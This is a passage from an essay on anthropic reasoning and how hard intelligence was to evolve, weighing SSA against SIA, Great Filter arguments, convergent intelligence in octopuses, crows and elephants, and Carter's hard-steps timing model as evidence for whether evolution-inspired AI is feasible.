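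If the reference class includes every animal with a nervous system, then under Hard Intelligence almost all its members would live on planets that never produced a civilisation. The share with human-level minds would be about 10^1000 times smaller than under Non-hard Intelligence, so SSA would support Non-hard about as strongly as SIA does. A natural reason to exclude worms is that they can't wonder why they exist, but SSA itself doesn't fix the boundary of the class. A wide enough class reverses the conclusion that most people draw from SSA.

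SSA also leaves the odds unchanged only if the universe is large enough to contain a civilisation under Hard Intelligence. In a universe no larger than the part we can see, Hard Intelligence would make a civilisation almost certain never to arise, so our existence would practically refute the hypothesis. For example, you might start with even odds between Hard and Non-hard, and think there is a 50 per cent chance that the universe is vast enough to make a civilisation certain even under Hard Intelligence. Learning that a civilisation exists then lowers the probability of Hard from 1/2 to 1/3. If you gave such a universe only a 1 per cent chance, the probability of Hard would fall to about 1 per cent. Some cosmological theories describe an infinite universe, or one so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere, so a defender of Hard Intelligence needs no exotic assumption about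 the universe's size.

Evidence about abilities that intelligent beings could do without is more useful. Shulman and Bostrom used the example of echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by listening for echoes. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 per cent or all of the planets with observers like us, and you think the two are equally likely. Under SSA, Earth is a random planet from that group, so finding echolocation here is a hundred times as likely if it exists on all of them, and the probability of that hypothesis rises to 100/101. In his slides, Shulman made the same comparison with 1 per cent and 90 per cent, which would give odds of 90 to 1.

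The calculation has the same form as God's Coin Toss, and it works because a civilisation can arise on a planet where nothing echolocates. If echolocation were very hard to evolve, most civilisations would find that no species on their planet had it. No civilisation could find that intelligence had failed to evolve on its planet, however hard intelligence was to evolve. Shulman concluded that an engineer is mistaken to treat the evolution of sonar and of intelligence on Earth within four billion years as the same kind of evidence.

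The echolocation estimate is too generous if we choose the example after seeing what evolved. If a thousand abilities each evolve on 1 per cent of planets, a typical planet will have about ten of them. A naturalist who picks one of those ten and runs the calculation will wrongly conclude that it is common. The odds of 100 to 1 apply only if we choose the ability before checking whether it evolved.

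The evidence also covers only what evolved after the history bats share with us. That history, which our existence required, produced nerves, complex cells and a habitable planet, and all of those could have taken extraordinary luck. If they did, echolocation could be easy to evolve for animals with nervous systems and still be almost absent from the universe. This limit matters little to an engineer who starts the search with simulated nervous systems. Similar evidence about abilities closer to intelligence than sonar, such as problem-solving in crows and octopuses, can therefore support the narrower form of the premise that the evolutionary argument needs.

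### What SIA implies about evolution

SIA supports a far stronger conclusion with far less information. If Hard and Non-hard Intelligence start out equally likely, SIA makes Non-hard about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard, because Non-hard implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard, the odds would still favour Non-hard by 10^976 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom remarked that a believer in SIA should gladly bet ten billion dollars against Hard Intelligence to win a single cent.

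The factor is smaller when the alternative is less extreme. If one living planet in a million produces intelligence, SIA favours Non-hard by only about a million to one, and a strong enough biological case for the alternative could outweigh that.

SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution. Part of our evidence is that humanity appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence arose quickly and reliably, the universe would have more civilisations but fewer late ones like ours.

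A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose that intelligence has the same small chance of arising in each million years, and count the planets on which it first arises after 4.5 billion years. The number is highest if the average wait is also 4.5 billion years. If the average wait is ten times shorter, the number is about 800 times smaller, because nearly every planet has produced a civilisation long before. If the average wait is ten times longer, the number is only about four times smaller. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggested that SIA seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, in which intelligence typically takes several billion years and arises fairly reliably, though not on every planet with life. This difficulty is low enough for the evolutionary argument to work.

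### The empty sky

Our evidence also includes the absence of any sign of other civilisations. If civilisations were common and usually spread through space, one of them might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, and others might be visible from here. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever prevents lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread across galaxies. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) sets out his question of how much of the filter we have already passed. Most of it is behind us if life almost never starts, but ahead of us if civilisations usually destroy themselves or cannot travel between stars.

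SIA favours a barrier after intelligence over one before it, because only the earlier barrier reduces the number of observers like us. Suppose you are 99.9 per cent confident that the sky is empty because intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10^1000, and give a 0.1 per cent chance to the view that intelligence evolves reliably but something later stops it from spreading. After the SIA adjustment, the second view is about 10^997 times as likely as the first. Catastrophe is one of the explanations that become more likely, though Shulman and Bostrom noted that the later barrier could be something else, since advanced civilisations might forbid newcomers from doing anything that others could easily detect.

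Someone who accepts SIA can therefore still hold the premise even though we see no signs of alien civilizations, but this lack of evidence makes our own future look worse. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three rules to the Great Filter and found that all three can raise the estimated risk of human extinction. SSA does so only under some numerical assumptions, while the other two do so reliably.

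Grace also drew a conclusion about AI that works against the evolutionary argument. Powerful AI should be better than people at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel and communication. If it were easy to build, some civilisation would probably have built it and spread, and the sky would not look empty. SIA then supports the premise that intelligence evolves easily, but also counts against AI capable of interstellar travel being easy to build. Shulman and Bostrom replied that the strength of this effect depends on how likely the other explanations of the Great Filter are. This is a fair answer as far as it goes, because if interstellar travel is impossible for everyone, the empty sky is not evidence about how hard AI is to build.

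*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) considers universes that expanding civilisations have almost completely filled. Using SSA, one could say that we live in the small part they haven't reached. The paper also points out that a universe with almost no civilisations may have conditions that hold back complex life, in which case SIA-style reasoning counts against our being there.

Life on Mars would be more direct evidence. We could exist whether or not Mars had life, so our existence wouldn't bias the evidence. If life had started there separately, the discovery would show that life begins fairly easily. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars probes would find nothing, because finding life would suggest that more of the filter lies in our future. The discovery would give the evolutionary argument less support, since engineers can skip the origin of life.

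### Simulated observers and infinite worlds

The calculations so far assume that we are looking at a real galaxy that is fairly old and empty, and SIA undermines that assumption. In 2003 Bostrom argued that if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run so many that simulated people with our experiences would vastly outnumber real ones. Without SIA, one can doubt that such simulations are possible or that anyone would run them. Under SIA, even a small probability that they exist in huge numbers becomes a near certainty, because SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist.

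This changes what SIA implies about the Great Filter. Suppose that a civilisation that spreads through a galaxy creates a trillion times as many simulated people in our situation as there would be real people if every civilisation stayed at home. SIA then favours the spreading civilisation by a trillion to one, and it no longer favours a barrier in our future.

Once civilisations arise often enough to claim most of the matter and energy suitable for computing, making them more frequent adds hardly any simulated observers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the self-indication assumption therefore allows intelligence to evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of those resources go unclaimed. They added that the simulation hypothesis itself favours the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would help a civilisation to run enormous simulations.

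This is awkward support for the evolutionary argument. If we are simulated, the simulators' civilisation is the one that evolved without help, and our fossil record is a guide to their evolution only if they copied that evolution faithfully. Shulman and Bostrom followed Chalmers in holding that most ordinary beliefs would still be roughly true inside a simulation, but beliefs about how often intelligence evolves outside it may not be among them.

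SIA has a deeper problem with infinity. If you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in such a world, even without astronomical evidence. For example, if a world has a prior probability of one in a trillion but 10^20 times as many observers like you as the alternatives, SIA makes it a hundred million times as likely as they are. As the number of observers grows without limit, the probability approaches 1.

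Certainty that the world is infinite also removes the basis for the factor of 10^1000. In an infinite universe with enough variety, infinitely many planets produce observers like us under both Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, so there are no more of them under one than under the other. A supporter of SIA can recover the factor by comparing the number of such planets in a given volume of space, but that is an additional rule for counting observers, which has to be defended separately. Carlsmith prefers SIA, but one of the things he especially dislikes about it is that it breaks down in infinite cases.

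### Which rule to use

In his slides, Shulman called SIA's support for easy evolution "almost an a priori argument", because it overwhelms most starting opinions almost regardless of the data. Critics of SIA make the same complaint using Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe that the evidence supports equally, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they plan an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Critics argue that anyone who finds this absurd should be equally uneasy about a philosopher who tells biologists that intelligence must be easy to evolve.

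Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, and he opens his case for SIA with one of its worst examples. God flips a fair coin and creates one person on heads or a million on tails, and you wake up as one of those people. Under SIA, the probability of heads is about one in a million, while under SSA it stays at one half. Carlsmith still thinks SSA has worse problems, especially its reliance on a reference class that nobody knows how to define. The chimpanzee example shows that this objection applies to the evolutionary premise, because our existence is either worthless or overwhelming evidence depending on which creatures are in the reference class.

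SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Suppose that humanity will have either 200 billion members in total or 200 trillion, and that you were born among the first 200 billion. If the reference class is all humans, your early position is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, so SSA gives you strong reason to expect humanity to end soon. This is the Doomsday Argument, which uses no evidence about specific threats to human survival.

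The *Noonday argument* extends the objection, arguing that penalising theories for containing more observers distinguishable from oneself leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Taken alone, such a penalty would favour Hard Intelligence, under which other civilisations are extremely rare. Shulman and Bostrom's use of SSA avoids this penalty because every member of their reference class shares the evidence they consider, which is having evolved.

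Other rules don't clearly settle the matter. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* discusses full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), under which you consider how probable it is that anybody with exactly your memories exists. A larger population makes that more probable, so FNC, much like SIA, tends to favour populous universes and hence easy evolution. The paper also discusses a rule called FIC, which adds a sampling step like the one in SSA. This step removes the bias towards large populations, and with it the automatic support for the evolutionary premise.

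Some people choose between the rules by asking how one should bet, and Shulman listed collective betting as one motive for SIA. In God's Coin Toss, suppose that everyone bets a dollar on tails at even odds before learning their room number. The group loses ten dollars on heads and wins a thousand on tails, so people who want the largest total winnings should bet as SIA recommends. If one person instead bets one dollar for the whole group, the group wins or loses only that dollar, and SSA's even odds are right.

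The same reasoning would apply to civilisations deciding whether to invest in AI on the assumption that intelligence was non-hard. Vastly more civilisations would benefit from that decision if Non-hard Intelligence were true. Someone who wants the best total result across all of them should therefore act on the assumption, but this gives them no new evidence about whether it is true. Carlsmith also makes his case without relying on betting, and doesn't regard it as the only test a rule should pass.

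A forecaster who can't choose between SSA and SIA could average their answers. Suppose that, before considering our existence, you think there is a 50 per cent chance that intelligence was hard to evolve. With a reference class of intelligent beings in a sufficiently large universe, SSA leaves that at 50 per cent, while SIA reduces it almost to zero. If you think each rule is equally likely to be right, the average is 25 per cent. If you give SIA only a 10 per cent chance, the average is 45 per cent. SIA's factor of 10^1000 cannot push the average lower, because SIA's answer is weighted by how likely you think the rule is to be right. To reduce the remaining doubt, you would need evidence from Earth's history that would have looked different if intelligence had been hard to evolve.

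## Evidence from intelligence that evolved more than once

Under SSA, intelligence outside our own ancestry is useful evidence for the same reason echolocation is. A civilisation needs one line of ancestors that reached human-level intelligence, but it doesn't need other lineages to be intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability.

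Finding a second lineage that independently made the step from the simplest brains to animals that learn, remember and use tools can be strong evidence that the step is easy. Suppose half of all civilisations share their planet with such a lineage if the step is easy, but only one in a million do if it is hard. Finding one is then 500,000 times as likely if the step is easy, so someone who began 99 per cent sure that it was hard should end up thinking there is only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that it is.

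### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and its descendants also include earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They have good memories, communicate by visual signals and use tools. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) adds that they solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields.

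The ancestor we share with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to catch insects, and pass on their ways of using these tools. They also deceive one another to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors. Shulman and Bostrom cited a review that considered elephants comparable to the non-human great apes.

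Each case is evidence only about what happened after the lineages separated. The octopus lineage separated from ours earliest, so octopuses are the best evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to complex learning did not take extraordinary luck. Crows and elephants are evidence that advanced abilities could develop without extraordinary luck from the brains of early land vertebrates and early mammals, respectively. Their lineages separated from ours later, but their brains are more like ours, so their intelligence is more plausibly of the same kind.

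The octopus is good evidence that engineers would not have to simulate the evolution of worms into clever animals on many planets before it succeeded. But intelligence may still have been hard to evolve. Suppose you give a 60 per cent chance that no step after the first nervous systems was hard, 20 per cent that the hard step came between worms and clever animals, and 20 per cent that it came between clever animals and humans. Ruling out the second possibility lowers the total chance of a hard step from 40 to 25 per cent, but raises the chance that the hard step came between clever animals and humans from 20 to 25 per cent. In his slides, Shulman listed a further possibility, that the common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain.

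### Whether animal intelligence scales

Octopuses and crows may think in ways that suit their lives but could never develop into human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with chess programs, which beat people at chess although their methods don't transfer easily to other tasks. If octopus intelligence is limited in this way, its evolution shows only that intelligence of that kind is easy to evolve.

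A crow that bends wire, hides food and deceives rivals has abilities that look more general than those of a chess program, which does one thing, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the animals. But similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and nobody has seen an octopus lineage evolve further towards human abilities. The weight these animals deserve as evidence therefore depends partly on how closely their brains resemble ours.

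### Luck in a shared ancestor

Convergent evolution can also make a trait seem more likely to evolve than it is, because both lineages may have inherited the same lucky development from a common ancestor. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* gives the example of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar body shapes separately. But both are vertebrates, and invertebrates under the same conditions don't develop that shape.

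Shulman and Bostrom used the example of eyes. Human, octopus and fly eyes have very different structures and seem to have evolved separately. Yet all of them detect light with proteins called opsins, and their development relies on shared regulatory genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Every intelligent brain that evolved later might likewise have needed some obscure feature of the ancestor we share with octopuses, and that feature might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

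The lineages also evolved on the same planet, so the same events could affect them all. Crows, elephants and humans all descend from survivors of the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs. If intelligence could spread on land only after such a disaster, these animals all depended on the same accident, and they aren't independent evidence that intelligence can evolve without one. This would be a minor problem for an engineer, who can clear out a simulated population whenever it stops improving.

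### How separately birds and mammals evolved their brains

In mammals, advanced thinking depends heavily on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have no neocortex, and many of their corresponding neurons lie in clusters in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Both structures belong to the pallium, a part of the brain that all vertebrates have.

In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the ridge contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later the anatomist Luis Puelles found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. The disagreement affects the evidence from crows. If Karten was right, the basic circuit already existed in an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and we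 might be unable to tell how much luck it took to produce. If Puelles was right, the circuit evolved at least twice.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly favour separate evolution. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. All three animals have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, to find out when each group develops. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse they form after other cortical neurons. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, whereas the last to form in the part of the ridge the team studied are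 not part of the circuit.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared these circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop very differently in the embryo. The comparison suggests a limit to this evidence, because both kinds of wing are modified from a front limb that the common ancestor already had.

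Bird and mammal brains also share some cell types. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, the preprint of the second *Science* study, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) catalogued about 92,000 cells from the chicken pallium and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice. The excitatory neurons, which activate others, were similar in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had diverged in most other areas.

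In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and their colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each cell type. They also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar across species, while excitatory neurons varied in how similar they were. All three teams found that one group of excitatory neurons in birds resembles those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

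According to Quanta Magazine, the neurobiologist Maria Tosches thinks the findings support Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks they are closer to Karten's view. Tosches also thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. That would help explain why similar circuits evolved twice, but the vertebrate starting point may itself have been lucky.

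The studies support the evolutionary argument in two small ways. The arrangement of the circuit probably didn't depend on luck in a single ancestor. It is also a little more plausible that bird intelligence would scale, because birds evolved circuits that work much like ours. The support is limited because the teams studied chickens, mice and lizards rather than crows, and the circuits they compared process information from the senses. Geckos have such circuits too but aren't known for planning or making tools, so crows' intelligence must depend on something more.

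### Whether neurons evolved twice

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so they might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. They worried about this more than about luck in Earth's geology, because computer models of neurons predict much of what real neurons do but may still miss something subtle and important.

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, cast doubt on the claim that nervous systems evolved only once. These transparent sea animals have a net of neurons but no centralised brain. According to *Evolutionary origin of the nervous system from Ctenophora prospective* (Sachkova, 2024), they were probably the first lineage to separate from all other animals. Sponges, the other main candidate, have no neurons. The palaeontologist Graham Budd told Science News that if comb jellies did separate first, either sponges lost a massive number of features or comb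 jellies evolved theirs independently.

The structure of the nerve net is a second reason for suspicion. In other animals, neurons are generally separate cells that pass signals across small gaps. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) found that the neurons in a comb jelly's net are fused, sharing one continuous membrane. According to The Transmitter's *First nerve net connectome shows how evolutionarily ancient nervous system coordinates movement*, Kei Jokura later reconstructed a comb jelly's balance organ from very thin slices and found three nerve-net neurons, which were also fused.

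Moroz and Romanova (2022), in *Alternative neural systems*, are confident that neurons evolved more than once. They argue that the ancestor of all animals had no nerves, and that the nerve nets of comb jellies evolved separately from the nervous systems of jellyfish, worms and vertebrates. Sachkova treats the question as open. An unusual nerve net could be a modified version of an inherited one, and comb jellies also have neurons outside the net. But Burkhardt told Science News that the net could have evolved independently even if sponges split from other animals before comb jellies did.

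If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, the worry about neurons would be considerably weaker. Their neurons would lie outside our ancestry, so the selection effect would not guarantee that we find them, and their existence would be evidence that neurons are fairly easy to evolve once animals exist. But comb jellies never evolved anything like an octopus's intelligence, so their neurons could not show that it is easy to evolve the kind that large brains can develop from, which is where Shulman suspected hidden luck. If neurons evolved only once, Shulman and Bostrom's worry remains, though engineers can study and copy living neurons without repeating their origin.

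### Why no second species reached human level

No other lineage has independently reached human-level intelligence, so convergence provides no direct evidence about the step from clever animals to people. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. The paper criticises what it calls the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, the idea that other species would take over the niche for intelligence if humans left it.

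Shulman and Bostrom offered another explanation for why no other species on Earth matches human intelligence. Humans have caused mass extinctions, including, they believed, those of all other human species, and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second from evolving, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet even if human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. Hannun makes the more general point that a trait can evolve in many lineages only if its niche has room for them, and this niche may have room for only one.

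Timing alone could also explain why we are the only species with human-level intelligence. Suppose a second lineage would reach that level, on average, about 10 million years after the first. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the chance that a second would have done so by now is about 3 per cent. We would then be alone in 97 per cent of cases if human-level intelligence were this easy to evolve, and in practically all cases if it were extremely hard. Someone who gave the two possibilities equal odds would barely change their mind on learning that we are alone. That fact would be strong evidence only against the idea that clever animals usually reach human-level intelligence within a few hundred thousand years.

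Pre-emption is a weaker explanation for why animals that can't make technology lack human-level intelligence. Octopuses, crows and elephants can handle objects with their arms, beaks and trunks, but whales and dolphins may not handle them well enough. A species with a human-level mind and a dolphin's body could have lived in the sea for millions of years without stopping our ancestors from evolving, and we have found no such species. This is modest evidence that the last step to human-level intelligence is not very easy, though it may only mean that such intelligence rarely benefits an animal that can't make tools.

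## Evidence from how long evolution took

Unlike convergent evolution, the date when humans appeared gives some evidence about the step from clever animals to people. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet will stay habitable for only about another 1.1 billion years, until the brightening Sun evaporates the oceans. If we treat Earth as a random draw from all planets with civilisations, as SSA allows, we can compare how often a civilisation would appear at that point if intelligence were easy to evolve with how often one would if it were hard.

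### Carter's argument

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, noticed that life on Earth had taken about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and that the Sun would burn steadily for about 10 billion. The two times differ by a factor of only about two and a half, although their causes, the complexity of living things and the weakness of gravity, are unrelated.

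Carter then considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours if nothing cut the process short. Nobody can calculate this from biology, so the typical time might be far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, far longer, or about the same. He set aside the last possibility as an unlikely coincidence. If the typical time were far shorter, a civilisation should have appeared while the Earth was young, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. If it were far longer, most planets would run out of time before intelligence evolved, and the few where it did evolve would usually need a large part of the time they had. Intelligence on Earth did take a large part of the available time, so he concluded that the typical time is far longer than the Sun's lifetime and that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

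The argument depends on starting with a very broad range for the typical time intelligence takes to evolve. Suppose you think this time is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 10^6 and 10^20 years. Of these fourteen bands, three are shorter than 10^9 years, one is comparable to the Earth's habitable period, and ten are longer. Our date of arrival rules out the three short bands, which leaves a 10 in 11 chance that the typical time is longer than the habitable period. If your range had stopped at 10^12 years, the chance would be only 2 in 3. Most of the conclusion therefore comes from the starting range, because our date of arrival does little to separate a typical time of 10^11 years from one of 10^19. Someone who accepts SIA would give far less weight to the long times.

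### Why hard steps look alike

Carter supposed that a civilisation can arise only after life has passed through a series of necessary steps. Most are easy, meaning that they almost certainly happen in the time available. Later writers call a step hard if its typical waiting time is longer than the habitable period. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) illustrates the difference with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get with hundreds of throws but hard with only a few.

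Evolution can move quickly when selection consistently favors change in the same direction. Carter calculated that strong selection directed steadily towards our present state could have produced us tens of thousands of times faster than evolution did. This is a rough guide to how much time an engineer might save by always selecting for intelligence. But it assumes that some useful mutation is available at every stage, which believers in Hard Intelligence deny.

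Hanson (1998), quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, used an analogy with locks to show what hard steps would look like in hindsight. Someone has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, the actual times would show fairly well which lock was which. Now suppose each person has only one hour to open all five, and you hear only about those who succeed. One successful run might have times of about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the other three take similar times, although one of them is a hundred times harder than another.

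This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average has about the same small chance of opening in every minute of the hour. If it opened within the hour, it is about equally likely to have opened in any of those minutes. The same is true of a lock that takes a million years on average. Far fewer people open the harder lock within the hour, but those who do are spread across the hour in almost the same way.

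The hard locks therefore open at effectively random points in the hour. Three random points divide the hour into four gaps, counting the time left at the end, and each gap averages fifteen minutes. Carter proved this result for steps of equal difficulty, and Hanson found in computer simulations that it nearly holds when the difficulties differ.

Life's early appearance on Earth is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Life appeared within about 400 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. If there were five hard steps and the origin of life was the first, it would have happened that early in about 31 per cent of histories in which all five steps were completed.

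### Counting the hard steps

The dates say little about how hard each step was, but they do limit how many hard steps there could have been. Call the habitable period *T* and the number of hard steps *n*. Each random point has a chance of *t*/*T* of falling before time *t*, so the chance that all of them do is:

(*t*/*T*)^*n*

Carter's model gives the same formula. If a step has a small constant chance λ of happening each year, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is about λ*t*. For *n* such steps, the chance is proportional to *t*^*n*. Dividing by the same expression for the whole period *T* cancels every λ, so the result depends on the number of steps but not on their difficulty.

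4.5 billion of the 5.6 billion years have passed, so *t*/*T* is about 0.80. The table shows how often a civilisation would arrive as early as we did, and the average gap between hard steps.

| Hard steps | Chance of arriving this early | Average gap (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 in 3 billion | 0.06 |

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that there were fewer than eight hard steps. That limit is loose, since with eight steps the chance of intelligence evolving at least as early as it did is still 17 per cent. The evidence against twenty steps is much stronger, and hundreds are practically impossible. The actual date is most probable with four or five steps, but it is about three-quarters as probable with two or nine, so it hardly distinguishes between these numbers.

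Carter's first count was lower. He allowed for the Sun's full 10 billion years, which made our arrival look early, and found that one or two hard steps fitted best. He had expected many more, because the fossil record seems to show steady progress through many difficult stages, such as the evolution of the placenta. He suggested that either the Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, or many of the stages might have been unnecessary. He preferred the second explanation, because he saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have produced a civilisation.

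Later climate models supported the first explanation, with between 1 and 1.9 billion years left for life on land. A shorter future allows more hard steps, so *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* raises Carter's count. Watson's (2008) best guess was about four.

Intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve even if it required only a few hard steps. A single step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000 would be enough for Hard Intelligence. But the limit on the number of hard steps does rule out the possibility that luck carried our ancestors through hundreds or thousands of unlikely improvements and that the steady progress in the fossil record is an illusion. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary evolution was enough to produce something like the progress we see between the few hard steps. Engineers trying to recreate intelligence would therefore be copying a process that needed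 extraordinary luck at most a few times.

### Hard steps close to humans

Engineers need to know whether any of the hard steps came late, in the development of brains. Shulman and Bostrom inferred with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. One hard step in that period is consistent with the timing, because if the last step led to human intelligence, we would expect to find ourselves living soon after it. For two to have occurred, one of the other steps would also have to fall by chance in those 6 million years out of 4.5 billion. If there were seven hard steps in all, the probability of that is under 1 per cent.

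In his slides, Shulman extended the limit to the period since the first primates, which he dated to between 55 and 85 million years ago. The same calculation gives a chance of 7 to 11 per cent, so this claim is less secure. He added that if few hard steps lie near humans in evolutionary history, AI might go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to the human level with little warning.

An engineer who starts with simulated neurons can apply the formula to the time since neurons appeared. If they appeared 600 million years ago, the Earth then had 1.7 billion habitable years left, and we arrived about a third of the way through them. The chance of a civilisation arriving this early is 35 per cent with one hard step after neurons, 12 per cent with two and 4 per cent with three. This is good evidence against a long series of hard steps in the evolution of brains, but it is compatible with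 one. Carter suggested that the hard steps were the genetic code and the "final breakthrough in cerebral development", and an engineer who starts with neurons can't skip the second.

### Where the model can fail

All of these limits assume that hard steps take a long time because evolution keeps trying until it succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that a planet might instead get only one chance. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet with animals, but only one design in a million can develop into a human-level brain. If the first design to appear fills every niche, nearly all planets are stuck with one that cannot. The lucky planets would reach intelligence on an ordinary schedule, so we could not tell from the timing that they had been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom argued that engineers can escape such dead ends, like other local optima, more easily than evolution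 can. That helps engineers who can recognise a bad design, but those who rely on blind search might have to start again a million times.

The model also assumes that hard steps are permanent, although an asteroid could wipe out every species that had made one. Life would then need to complete the steps quickly, before the next disaster undid them, and we would underestimate how many there were. If disasters strike at a constant rate, the chance of avoiding them falls exponentially with time, while the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as *t*^*n*. For three steps and a disaster every 500 million years on average, the product of the two is highest at 1.5 billion years. Shulman and Bostrom thought that at plausible rates of disaster, the extra opportunities from having more time would offset much of this effect.

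In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) added such disasters to Carter's model. They found that hard steps can then happen rapidly or in clusters, so earlier counts may be too low. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the steps also become more frequent towards the present. They suggested that the growth of complexity over the past 500 million years might include hard steps that earlier work had overlooked. Most brain evolution happened in that period, so this possibility weakens the evidence that few hard steps followed the first neurons.

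The limit of about seven hard steps depends most on the length of the habitable period. Some other process could have made the Earth uninhabitable for large animals much sooner than the Sun will. If only 100 million years had remained, a civilisation that needed seven hard steps would arrive as early as ours 86 per cent of the time, and one that needed twenty would do so 64 per cent of the time, so the limit would disappear.

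Shulman and Bostrom replied that many planets stay habitable for longer than 5 billion years, even if Earth would not have. A star with 90 per cent of the Sun's mass lasts about 30 per cent longer, and stars somewhat lighter than the Sun are more common than stars like it. The extra time matters because, with twenty hard steps, a planet habitable for twice as long is about a million times as likely to complete them. Nearly all civilisations would then live on long-lasting planets, so finding ourselves on a short-lived planet would be evidence against twenty steps.

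Fixed delays are less of a problem. If life had to wait 2 billion years for oxygen to build up, the hard steps had to happen within the first 2.5 billion of the 3.6 billion years that were left. The chance of arriving this early with seven steps then falls from 22 to 8 per cent, so the limit on the number of hard steps becomes stricter.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter used only the date of our arrival. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, added the dates of earlier transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and multicellular bodies. They started with very broad ranges for how long each transition takes on average and revised them using the dates. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.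 As in Carter's argument, the dates can rule out short expected times, but the "many orders of magnitude" must come largely from the starting ranges. Given that we exist, the dates would look about the same for any expected time much longer than the Earth's lifetime.

Hanson and colleagues used the same model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) to build a theory of alien civilisations. With three hard steps, a planet that is habitable for ten times as long is a thousand times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars can burn for far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear much later than ours. They explain our early arrival by proposing that "loud" civilisations, which expand visibly through space, will leave no room for later ones.

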